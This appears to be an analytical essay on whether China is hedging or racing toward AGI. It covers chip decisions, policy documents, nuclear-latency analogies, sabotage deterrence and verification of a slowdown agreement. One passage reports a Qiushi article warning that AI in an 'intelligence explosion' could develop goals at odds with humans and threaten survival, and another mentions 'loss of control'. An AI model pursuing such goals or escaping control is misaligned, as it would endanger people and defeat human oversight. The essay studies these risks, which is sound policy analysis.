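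The best test so far of whether China is hedging or racing came after Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026, when Beijing held Chinese companies back from buying them. That decision made most sense if Beijing did not expect the decisive years to come before 2028 or 2029, the earliest that Chinese factories could have made up for the missing chips. It is therefore evidence against an urgent race and against a hedge built for an early sprint. It is consistent with a slower race, because Beijing's stated priority was its own chip industry, which a country planning to compete in the 2030s would want to protect.

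China's decision to turn down the chips is better evidence of whether it is in a hurry than years of data on the lag, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent chance that China is in a hurry. A seven-month lag is about as likely in either case, so it leaves the chance at 50 percent. If a country in a hurry would turn down the chips 10 percent of the time and any other country would do so 40 percent of the time, the refusal lowers the chance to 20 percent.

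The way China divides its scarce chips is also evidence that it isn't racing, though weaker evidence. If the estimates of total and training compute are both right, the share of its chips that China uses for training is less than half the US share. A government determined to race could raise that share by leaving fewer chips to serve users. But the two estimates come from different groups, and companies decide how to use most of the chips. They may serve customers first because they need the money.

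In early 2025 ChinaTalk's skeptic made a similar argument about where China had put its chips. China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them among small data centers, many of which were underused. The argument is weaker now that Huawei has a site as large as Horinger. The scattering may also reflect competition among provinces, which Beijing has had trouble stopping.

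Reserves with no commercial purpose would be the clearest sign of a hedge, because a country focused on adopting AI would not pay for them and a country racing to AGI would use them. The known examples that might qualify all have other explanations. Chip companies used their stockpile of foreign memory for ordinary production, travel restrictions on researchers also prevent leaks, and empty server racks are common where local officials have overbuilt. Contracts that let the state take back rented chips, or finished buildings that officials had told companies to leave empty, would be much harder to explain in other ways. Nobody has reported either, though a government could keep such contracts secret.

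### What Chinese documents commit the state to

The State Council issued its AI Plus plan in August 2025. The plan aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). The Jamestown Foundation argues that the plan in effect makes "applied AGI" a benchmark of national modernization. But none of the passages it quotes from the plan contains the Chinese term for AGI, and the foundation describes the abilities they cover as "AGI-adjacent".

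Qian finds that state-backed labs interpret the plan creatively to justify work on AGI, so it can still support frontier research. In public, the Party continues to stress the economy. *The intelligent economy* (People's Daily, November 2026) illustrated the promise of AI with factory robots, smart cars and driverless mining trucks.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, is more explicit. It calls for China to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in Qian's translation. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. When the Politburo used it in 2023, People's Daily explained a couple of months later that it meant systems that handle many tasks rather than specialized ones. Qian argues that this milder translation no longer works, because the new plan separately mentions general-purpose large models (通用大模型). She is probably right, since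 the plan would otherwise name nearly the same thing twice.

Even so, "explore" commits the government to very little. The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026) reports that the Party's earlier recommendations for the plan named quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces, robots and 6G among the new drivers of growth, and urged planners to explore diverse technical routes. A government might write this to keep an option on AGI, or because it funds a little of everything.

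Whether Xi appears to be hedging or racing depends partly on how his words are translated. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China should 占领先机、赢得优势 in AI. The Jamestown Foundation translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", but elsewhere in the same article as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". 先机 means an early opportunity or the initiative, and nothing in the phrase means "decisive". Readers of the first translation could conclude that Xi already believes AI will give somebody a decisive advantage, when he may only have been urging officials to start early. In ChinaTalk's account of the session, Xi emphasized self-reliance and applications, as he had since 2018.

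In July 2026, in the main speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi mentioned "loss of control" (失控) as a danger specific to AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, says this was his first known mention of it. He also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险), which Arcesati thinks could mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves. She cautions that it is unclear whether he shares the concerns of AI safety researchers abroad.

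Xi also renewed China's commitment to open-source AI. Open-sourcing lets rivals copy a lab's best work, so it would be an odd choice for a government that thought its labs were close to a decisive advantage. A country that is behind loses much less by publishing. Kendra Schaefer of the consulting firm Trivium China sees another motive, making other countries depend on Chinese technology. None of DigiChina's five contributors reports a pledge to reach AGI first, or a plan to wait for evidence and then race.

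The strongest official language appeared in mid-November, in an article in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the article warned that in a 智能爆发, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Many English readers translate the phrase as "intelligence explosion", the standard term for runaway self-improvement, but some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". Sheehan considers the article the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers may see it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy, and it did not call for slowing down.

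If "explosion" is the right translation, the authors accept the mechanism behind most of the runaway leads in Sytsma's model. But they present it as a danger to everyone rather than an advantage to whoever gets there first. An official who believed them could favor either a sprint to control the technology first or an agreement to stop. The article therefore shows that the Party's theorists take very powerful AI seriously but reveals little about whether Beijing would race for it.

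Chinese officials have been clearer about refusing to slow down. In September the state security minister called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint. The Russian-language report *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* (2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of the government's advisory committee on AI, as saying in December that development comes first. But a follower has a reason to refuse to slow down whether or not it is racing, because if both sides slowed down, it could stay behind.

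### What the companies want

Several Chinese companies have stated aims well beyond the government's. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and a leaked transcript shows him telling investors much the same in May 2026. Tang Jie, the co-founder of Z.AI (Zhipu), told employees in July that the company would spend two years working on AI that can improve itself. He also promised to put billions of dollars into safety, including research on how AI systems make decisions.

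Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's "ultimate goal" in early 2025 and by September had raised the goal to artificial superintelligence. He argued for it on commercial grounds, saying that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most of what people do would create the largest industry in the world. A company can believe this without expecting that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage. jacquesthibs suspects that most Chinese AI companies are in roughly this position, convinced about AGI but not about superintelligence, though Alibaba may be an exception because Wu has since made superintelligence its goal.

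Other leading figures disagree. Robin Li of Baidu has said that today's best AI is far from AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China to concentrate on practical problems. The scholar Jiang Yuhao argued in a policy journal that AI spending has not produced broad productivity gains, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

Chinese labs' declared aims are an unreliable guide to their pursuit of AGI, because they can overstate or understate it. Z.AI's chief executive described his route to AGI shortly before the company went public, when he had an obvious reason to sound ambitious. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed lab in Shanghai claimed that its system had found more than 100 new network designs in two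 days, and presented the work as serving the AI Plus targets. Qian regards the work at MiniMax and the Shanghai lab as attempts at recursive self-improvement, although neither organization used the term.

Chinese researchers also often mean something different by AGI. Many expect it to require robots that learn from the physical world. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, defines AGI as machines that can perceive, act in and adapt to their physical and social surroundings. Qian thinks this view is partly sincere and partly convenient, since it makes chips less important and China's factories more so. The view also makes the tests above harder to apply, because spending on factory robots could count as adoption, frontier work or both. If Beijing did start a sprint, it might not aim for the kind of software American labs are trying to build.

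The government can use the companies' ambitions without sharing them or running an AGI program of its own. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.AI claimed to have done so. But the H200 decision shows that the government will also hold the companies back when it has other priorities. ChinaTalk concluded in 2025 that asking whether "China" is racing wrongly treats the country as a single actor. Companies can race with too few chips while the government puts adoption first, and from outside that combination looks a lot like a hedge.

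### Whether anyone in China calls it an option

No Chinese official, document or executive quoted in this debate describes the country's policy as keeping open the option to sprint toward AGI. Outsiders infer that strategy from China's lag behind the frontier, Chinese talk of exploring AGI and the state's ability to mobilize.

Among Chinese researchers, Yao comes closest to describing a hedging strategy in his remarks about reproducing proven methods, but he was talking about what labs are good at and wished they would take more risks. Among officials, Ding Xuexiang, who heads the commission that would probably coordinate a sprint, comes closest. He said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". That statement is consistent with hedging, but also with having no interest in racing or wanting to reassure Washington.

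The lack of a Chinese statement is only modest evidence against a deliberate hedge, because a secret plan would also go unannounced. The H200 decision and the missing reserves are stronger evidence. They suggest that if China has an option to sprint, it is mostly a by-product of companies pursuing their own aims and provinces building too much. Such an option costs the government little, but possibly nobody has decided what would trigger it or checked that the parts would work together.

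ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that a change of course would show up as a new tone in public statements and a radical concentration of resources. By November 2026 the tone had begun to change, first with the AGI clause in the Five-Year Plan and then with the *Qiushi* article, but resources were still spread among competing companies.

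## How rivals read unused capacity

American officials can see China's data centers, its spare electricity and the Party commission that might direct a sprint toward AGI, but they cannot be sure whether Beijing plans one. If they mistake an accidental reserve for a deliberate one and try to weaken it, they may persuade Beijing that it needs such a plan.

### The follower's dilemma

A follower may benefit from letting the leader see its reserves. The leader might hold back for fear of provoking a sprint, or relax its chip controls in return for a promise to stand down. But the leader can also attack reserves it can see. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller describes possible targets, including chip factories, data centers, power stations, AI models and the people who build them,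 and methods ranging from hacking and sabotage to assassination and missile strikes. A follower that hides its reserves avoids much of this danger, but it cannot use them to deter a leader that does not know they exist.

In the worked example, the chance to sprint late was worth 13 before the holding cost of 5, which left 8. Suppose that showing the reserves brings a benefit B but also a chance q that the leader destroys them. Then:

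Hedging in the open = −5 + B + (1 − q) × 13

To do as well in the open as it would in secret, the follower needs a B of at least 2.6 if q is 20 percent and at least 6.5 if q is 50 percent. Hiding the reserves also adds to the holding cost. If it added 2, a B of 0.6 would justify openness when q is 20 percent.

Nuclear powers avoid part of this dilemma with submarines, because rivals know roughly how many submarines exist but not where they are. A large data center cannot move, and one that draws 170 megawatts, as Horinger does, is hard to hide. A follower could spread its chips across ordinary sites, but the slow connections between them would make a single large training run harder.

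### What a reserve signals

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to make a threat believable. It can sink costs, by spending money on a step that a bluffer would not take, such as mobilizing troops. Or it can tie its hands, by making a public commitment that its leaders would suffer politically for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this makes war more likely because it is harder for them to back down.

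A reserve of chips or empty data centers is a sunk cost, so building one can signal that a follower is serious about sprinting. Suppose the leader offers to relax its chip controls if a follower that seems ready to sprint stands down. The offer is worth 20 to a follower that would sprint and 8 to one that is bluffing. If the reserve costs 10 and has no other use, only the serious follower builds it. If the owner can recover 4 by renting out the chips, the net cost falls to 6 and the bluffer builds it too. Renting out reserve chips therefore makes a hedge cheaper but less convincing to rivals.

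Even a convincing reserve shows only that the follower can sprint and might. The leader also wants to know whether the follower will wait, and spending on readiness is no evidence that it will.

A promise not to sprint is harder to believe than a threat to do so. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how rivals can fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to fighting, because one would have a reason to break it later. A hedged follower creates this problem by keeping the option to sprint in case circumstances change. It could promise not to sprint unless the leader came close to a decisive advantage, but that is when the leader would most want it to hold back.

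Mueller advises governments to expect that actions will reassure a rival more than words. Beijing made a sacrifice when it held companies back from buying H200 chips, but it could change its instructions at any time. The decision may reassure Washington about the next year or two, but it gives little evidence of what Beijing will do in 2030.

### Lessons from nuclear latency

The best-studied case of unused capacity is nuclear latency, the ability to build a nuclear weapon in a country that has not built one. It usually depends on plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, because enriched uranium or plutonium is the hardest part of a bomb to get. *Almost Nuclear* (2015), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, introduced a dataset of about 250 such plants since 1939 in about 30 countries, most of which never built a bomb.

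In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), Vipin Narang separates hedging from three ways of actively pursuing a weapon, which are sprinting, hiding, and building under a great power's protection. He also distinguishes among hedgers:

- Technical hedgers acquire the technology without a plan to turn it into a weapon.
- Insurance hedgers, such as Japan, want to be able to build a bomb quickly if their protector abandons them.
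- Hard hedgers, such as India before it decided to build an arsenal, develop much of what a weapons program needs but put off the final decision.

China's AI reserves resemble technical hedging if they are mostly a by-product, but would be closer to hard hedging if officials built them for a sprint. The difference matters to Washington because pressure might push a technical hedger into a decision it had not planned. Insurance hedging better describes a country that depends on American AI and fears losing access. The United States can reassure such a country by strengthening their alliance, but it can't offer China the same.

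In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe examines when nuclear latency brings concessions, using Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran as cases. A country needs enough capacity to make its threat to build a bomb believable. But as it gets closer to a bomb, its promise to stop becomes less believable, so the other side has less reason to make concessions in return. Volpe finds that a country bargains best around the point where it becomes able to produce fissile material, and that more capacity can weaken its position.

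Iran shows both the benefit and the danger of holding capacity in reserve. In 2015 it accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched more uranium to higher levels. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, when Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. A follower has no reason to give up its reserve if it expects the leader to take back what it offered in exchange.

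Japan has far more bomb material than Iran had, and nobody has attacked it. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, mostly stored in Britain and France. The roughly eight tonnes at home would be enough for about 1,000 bombs. But Japan is an American ally and accepts international inspection. Rivals and partners evidently judge unused capacity by who holds it as well as by its size. China's relationship with the United States resembles Iran's much more than Japan's, although China already has nuclear weapons.

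Statistical studies disagree about whether nuclear latency makes countries safer. Fuhrmann and Tkach's first analysis suggested that latent countries were less often the targets of military disputes. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark's *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017) found that latency did not reliably bring the benefits associated with nuclear weapons and could attract unwelcome attention.

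Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) finds that nuclear latency can strengthen deterrence and bring influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races. It finds that latency is more useful to a country that is not actively working on a bomb. Fuhrmann describes three ways latency can deter an attacker: the latent country might respond by building a bomb, it might build one during a long war and use it later, or the attacker might be unsure whether it already has one.

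These findings are hard to interpret because countries do not acquire nuclear latency at random. A country with dangerous neighbors is more likely both to build an enrichment plant and to end up in a dispute, so a simple comparison could make latency look provocative even if it isn't. Rich countries with strong allies are more likely to have latency and less likely to be attacked, which could make latency look protective.

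The deterrent effects that Fuhrmann describes would be weaker for AI if AGI quickly gave the first country or company to build it a decisive advantage. A latent nuclear state can threaten to build a bomb after an attack because it expects to survive long enough to do so, but an AI follower cannot make the equivalent threat once it no longer has time to respond.

States have also sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear program before it produced a weapon, and sometimes held back. Israel destroyed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, even though Syria had kept its reactor secret. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered striking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964. Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. Bombing Chinese data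 centers today would be more dangerous, because China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hacking, sabotage and export controls are more plausible responses to a visible reserve.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

For nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, as roughly what a country needs for a bomb. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent number of chips for AGI. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to drop to about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two to stay equally strict.

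Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that governments can estimate how many advanced chips a country has, because only a few companies can make them. But he doubts that outsiders could tell from observation alone whether those chips are being used for civilian or military work. The chips' owner may also be in a different country. Brundage suggests an accounting system in which a country explains how it uses most of its computing power and reduces the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level.

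Judging a rival's unused capacity would require a better count of its computing power than anyone has now. The high and low estimates of China's total AI computing power at the end of 2025 differ by 1.3 million H100 equivalents, or about 16 data centers the size of Horinger. An analyst could unknowingly be wrong about whether China has a reserve large enough for a sprint, though satellite images and electricity records would make a single enormous site easier to find.

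Inspecting a country's AI also exposes more than inspecting its nuclear plants. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, point out that an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the host country's conventional forces. An inspector who checks how a country uses its AI models may have to see algorithms, training data and military plans. Because civilian and military AI are so similar and widespread, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections that reveal enough to verify an agreement also reveal too much for either side to accept.

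They think governments can still make military systems easier to recognize. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles had similar launch arrangements. By the 1970s, both countries had put missiles in underground silos to help them survive an attack, while space agencies continued to launch large liquid-fueled rockets from above ground. This made the missiles easier to identify, although neither government had intended that.

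A follower could keep its reserve computing capacity on separate hardware, away from commercial data centers, and invite outsiders to confirm that it was idle. Rivals would then know the size of the reserve, but also exactly what to attack. The follower would also lose the rental income that makes a hedge affordable.

Chips go out of date much faster than plutonium, so a chip reserve has to keep growing to remain useful, whereas a country with 8 kilograms of plutonium can wait a decade and still have enough for a bomb. The leader therefore sees a continuing buildup even when the follower does not intend to sprint. In Volpe's account, a hedger is in the best bargaining position only if it stops at a recognizable point and says so. A nuclear hedger can do this, but an AI hedger has no obvious stopping point.

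### American readings of Chinese capacity

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *Situational Awareness* (2024) against dismissing China because it was behind. He expected the Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI as AI revenues grew and AI began to automate software engineering. He thought China could then compete by building more data centers than the United States and stealing American algorithms, and that the 7-nanometer chips it could already make were good enough. In his view, the main obstacle to building the largest training clusters would be industrial mobilization, perhaps above all supplying the 100 gigawatts of power they might need. He thought China was better than the United States at building power plants.

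His point about electricity has held up well, since China added more than five times that much generating capacity in 2025. His view of chips has not held up well, because two years later a memory shortage was holding Huawei's output to a small fraction of Nvidia's. Theft could still make China's existing chips more valuable. If Chinese spies stole a finished AGI, China would need chips only to run and improve it, not to train it. An American official who takes this possibility seriously will see danger even in a Chinese reserve that looks too small for a sprint.

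Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence. He imagines sensors that find every submarine, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and factories that make thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. If he is right, a rival's sprint threatens national survival, and a preventive attack might seem worth the risk.

Fearon, by contrast, sees little reason for extreme measures to stop a rival from reaching AGI first, as he argues in his essay for Kreps and colleagues. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to work at once, and nobody could test it beforehand. The target country could add decoys, program its missiles before launch so that they needed no further communication, or hide nuclear devices in the attacker's country. He points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous even though its economy is tiny beside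 America's.

Fearon's argument is strong against a plan that has to work perfectly the first time, but weaker against slower pressure, such as economic dominance or constant hacking, which might seriously harm a follower without ever justifying a nuclear response. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe AGI can do. If American leaders accepted Aschenbrenner's view, China's unused capacity could provoke an attack even if Fearon were right.

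*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes a more cautious view of Chinese intentions. Stokes describes China's approach to AGI as a messy, unfinished mixture. AGI is becoming a higher priority, he writes, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. He also doubts that building AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost.

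Even so, Stokes wants Washington to run an exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first. At an online event, he said agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, such as state-backed espionage or military strikes on Chinese data centers.

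Stokes recommends only preparing for an attack. But American planning for a last resort looks much like planning for an early strike, so Beijing would have the same trouble interpreting it that Washington has with Chinese reserves. His recommendation to prepare for theft is also a follower's hedge, even though the United States is currently ahead.

Other American thinkers want to make the threat of sabotage public. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that aggressively sought to dominate through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or, if necessary, by attacking its data centers. The three men argue that the AI superpowers are already in this position because such projects are easy to sabotage.

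The ability to sabotage the leader could make a hedge more valuable. In the earlier timing example, a prepared follower needed 15 months to respond and had a 54 percent chance of finishing before the window closed. If it could delay the leader by six months at the start, its chance would rise to about 69 percent and the value of hedging would rise from 9.4 to 15.5, before subtracting any losses from retaliation. If the leader delayed the follower's sprint by six months, the follower's chance would fall to about 42 percent and the value of hedging to 4.7.

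MAIM needs a threshold, however, so that a state knows which preparations its rivals will tolerate. It is unclear whether a reserve of 200,000 chips would count as a bid for dominance. If rivals tolerate reserves, each side can come close to a sprint without being stopped, but if they don't, they may sabotage a country that had no plan to race. The threat of sabotage also gives each side a reason to disperse and harden its data centers, which makes later sabotage less effective. Mueller notes that a country cannot both protect its AI sites as fully as possible and leave them vulnerable to reassure its rivals.

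A Lowy Institute essay rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence altogether. It relies on the idea of a "suicide region", in which a shared danger deters neither side because the winner takes nearly everything. If AGI gave a smaller or slower advantage, the threat of sabotage would have more time to work.

### The missile-gap reply

Critics say Washington is repeating an error from the early Cold War. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found no evidence for this claim in the commission's 793-page report, which mentioned AGI only a few times, always in connection with its own recommendation that America race.

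Obsolete compares this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military buildup. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens.

The technology industry also had reasons to exaggerate. According to a New Yorker report recounted by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

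The comparison is a good reason not to treat Chinese ambitions as proof of a program. But the commission's failure to show evidence does not prove that China has no program, and the evidence has changed since 2024. China's 2026 Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, and its labs are closer to the frontier than many Americans expected. A commenter on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* noted that people had wrongly thought Chinese AI was too far behind to matter, and were also surprised to find it open rather than a secret national project.

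American officials could eventually settle the missile gap question by counting Soviet launch sites in satellite photographs, which showed few. Data centers, unlike missiles, have everyday uses, and a photograph of one in China does not show whether the state could redirect its chips to a sprint toward AGI. A mistaken belief in an "AGI gap" could therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap did. Daniel Remler, whose work appears in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), recommends that policymakers assess the absolute risks of Chinese systems instead of asking who is ahead. That would help them respond to dangerous models that already exist, but it would not tell them how quickly China could build better ones.

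### How fear of a sprint can start one

A leader that speeds up because it fears a sprint may give the follower the evidence it has been waiting for. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern similarly argues that if America wins a race that only America is running, other countries will learn that AGI is possible, pick up clues about how to build it, and feel that they have to hurry. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders wanted to beat Hitler to the bomb but kept going after it became clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. Their success ensured that the Soviet Union would want a bomb too.

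Gwern mainly describes what would happen after the leader had shown the world an AGI. The same thing could happen earlier, because a follower may treat the leader's mobilization as evidence that AGI would be decisive. Suppose the follower puts the chance of a decisive AGI at 20 percent and would sprint above 35 percent. It believes the leader would mobilize 75 percent of the time if AGI were going to be decisive and 30 percent of the time if not. When it sees the leader mobilize, it should raise its estimate to about 38 percent and sprint.

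But the leader may have mobilized because it feared the follower's reserves. Suppose this fear makes the leader mobilize in half of the cases in which it otherwise would not have. It then mobilizes 87.5 percent of the time if AGI is going to be decisive and 65 percent of the time if not, so its mobilization is much weaker evidence that AGI will be decisive. The follower should raise its estimate of that chance only to about 25 percent and keep waiting. A follower that overlooks the effect of its own preparations will overestimate the chance and sprint.

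Correcting this mistake does not remove all the pressure. If AGI turns out to be decisive, a leader that has already mobilized will reach it sooner, leaving the follower less time to respond. The follower may then have to choose between sprinting on weak evidence and risking responding too late.

A preventive attack can have the same effect. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 strike on the Iraqi reactor led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret nuclear weapons program. Before the strike, Iraq had been developing technology that it might have used for a bomb, but it had not decided to build one.

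Milder pressure may also unify a follower's efforts. A comment under Larks's post quotes Steve Hsu as saying that people in China told him in 2024 that American chip controls had helped Chinese companies by uniting the domestic chip industry. Hsu's contacts had reasons to sound confident, and the controls still limit China severely. The controls can set China back several years and also convince it to build its own chip industry.

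Hostile language can weaken the officials and researchers who favor restraint. In July 2025 the White House opened its AI Action Plan by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures, Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer. This is one person's report, but a leader's rhetoric could plausibly change a follower's internal debate in this way.

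None of this shows that the leader should always slow down. If China were already sprinting in secret, American restraint would mostly help it catch up. In her essay in Kreps et al., Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when each side has to guess at the other's abilities and intentions. She thinks faster development could be safer if it were open enough for rivals to follow each other's progress. If both countries hedged, they would lengthen that period.

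Brundage disagrees with Kreps about speed because he thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. But openness and speed are separate choices. A leader could publish test results and the approximate scale of its training runs without accelerating, and a follower could describe its reserves without adding to them. Either disclosure would make the rival less likely to mistake ordinary growth for a sprint.

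### Reserves and an agreement to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and then seeking global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators inside a company could see which models it was training. They would learn much less about latent capacity, which may be another company's chips, an empty building or a ministry's plan to move researchers. Members of a global agreement that relied on these evaluators could therefore verify that nobody was sprinting, but not how quickly somebody could start.

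That speed affects whether an agreement holds. Suppose a country would gain 10 from a secret sprint and lose 15 if it were caught. It keeps the agreement only if its chance of getting caught is above two-thirds. If inspectors have an 8 percent chance of discovering the sprint each month, they would catch a country that starts from scratch and needs 24 months about 86 percent of the time, so it would keep the agreement. A well-prepared country that needs only six months would be caught about 39 percent of the time, so it would break the agreement. To deter the prepared country, the inspectors would need to raise their monthly chance of discovery to about 17 percent.

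Aschenbrenner considers any such agreement unstable because it would be too easy to break out of. He thinks a lead of a few months during rapid self-improvement could be decisive, so each side would fear that the other was about to cheat. He would rely instead on an alliance of democracies with a large enough lead to slow down when safety required it.

But reserves on both sides can make cheating less attractive. If the victim could restart quickly, the cheater would gain less from a head start. If that reduced the gain from 10 to 5 in the example, a 39 percent chance of discovery would be enough to deter a six-month sprint. Jonathan Schell proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons in *The Abolition* (1984). Countries would give up their bombs but keep the ability to rebuild them, and knowing that rivals could rebuild would discourage cheating.

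In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), Thomas Schelling warned that disarmed countries would keep "hair-trigger" plans to rebuild their arsenals, so a crisis could become a race to rearm. The same could happen between two countries that had paused AI development. If each could reach AGI in a six-month sprint and feared that a two-month head start would be decisive, a false report of cheating could start a race. Unused capacity on both sides is safest when a short head start matters little, which is also when each side needs that capacity less.

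For that reason, an agreement might have to limit readiness as well as research. Each side could count its largest clusters, announce before moving chips into a single site, and keep its empty buildings open to inspection. A follower would give up more under such rules than the leader, because the leader could stop while far ahead and still have more chips. China would probably want something in return, such as access to foreign chips or to some of the benefits of American models. Brundage suggests making access to chips conditional on inspection, which would give a follower a continuing reason to comply, but those chips would also increase its latent capacity.

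Governments have so far taken less ambitious steps. CNAS reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. On September 25, after the two leaders met again, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, The Express Tribune reported. It is unclear from the two names whether the talks will focus on AGI and its successors or on AI in general.

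Before the May meeting, Stokes and Remler recommended talks on military AI that could prevent accidents without placing unrealistic limits on innovation, according to CNAS. Such talks could also help prevent rivals from misreading unused capacity. If China began moving thousands of chips to one site for a commercial project, its officials could explain the move before American analysts mistook it for a sprint. But a government that was starting a sprint would offer the same explanation, so Washington would still need a way to check it.
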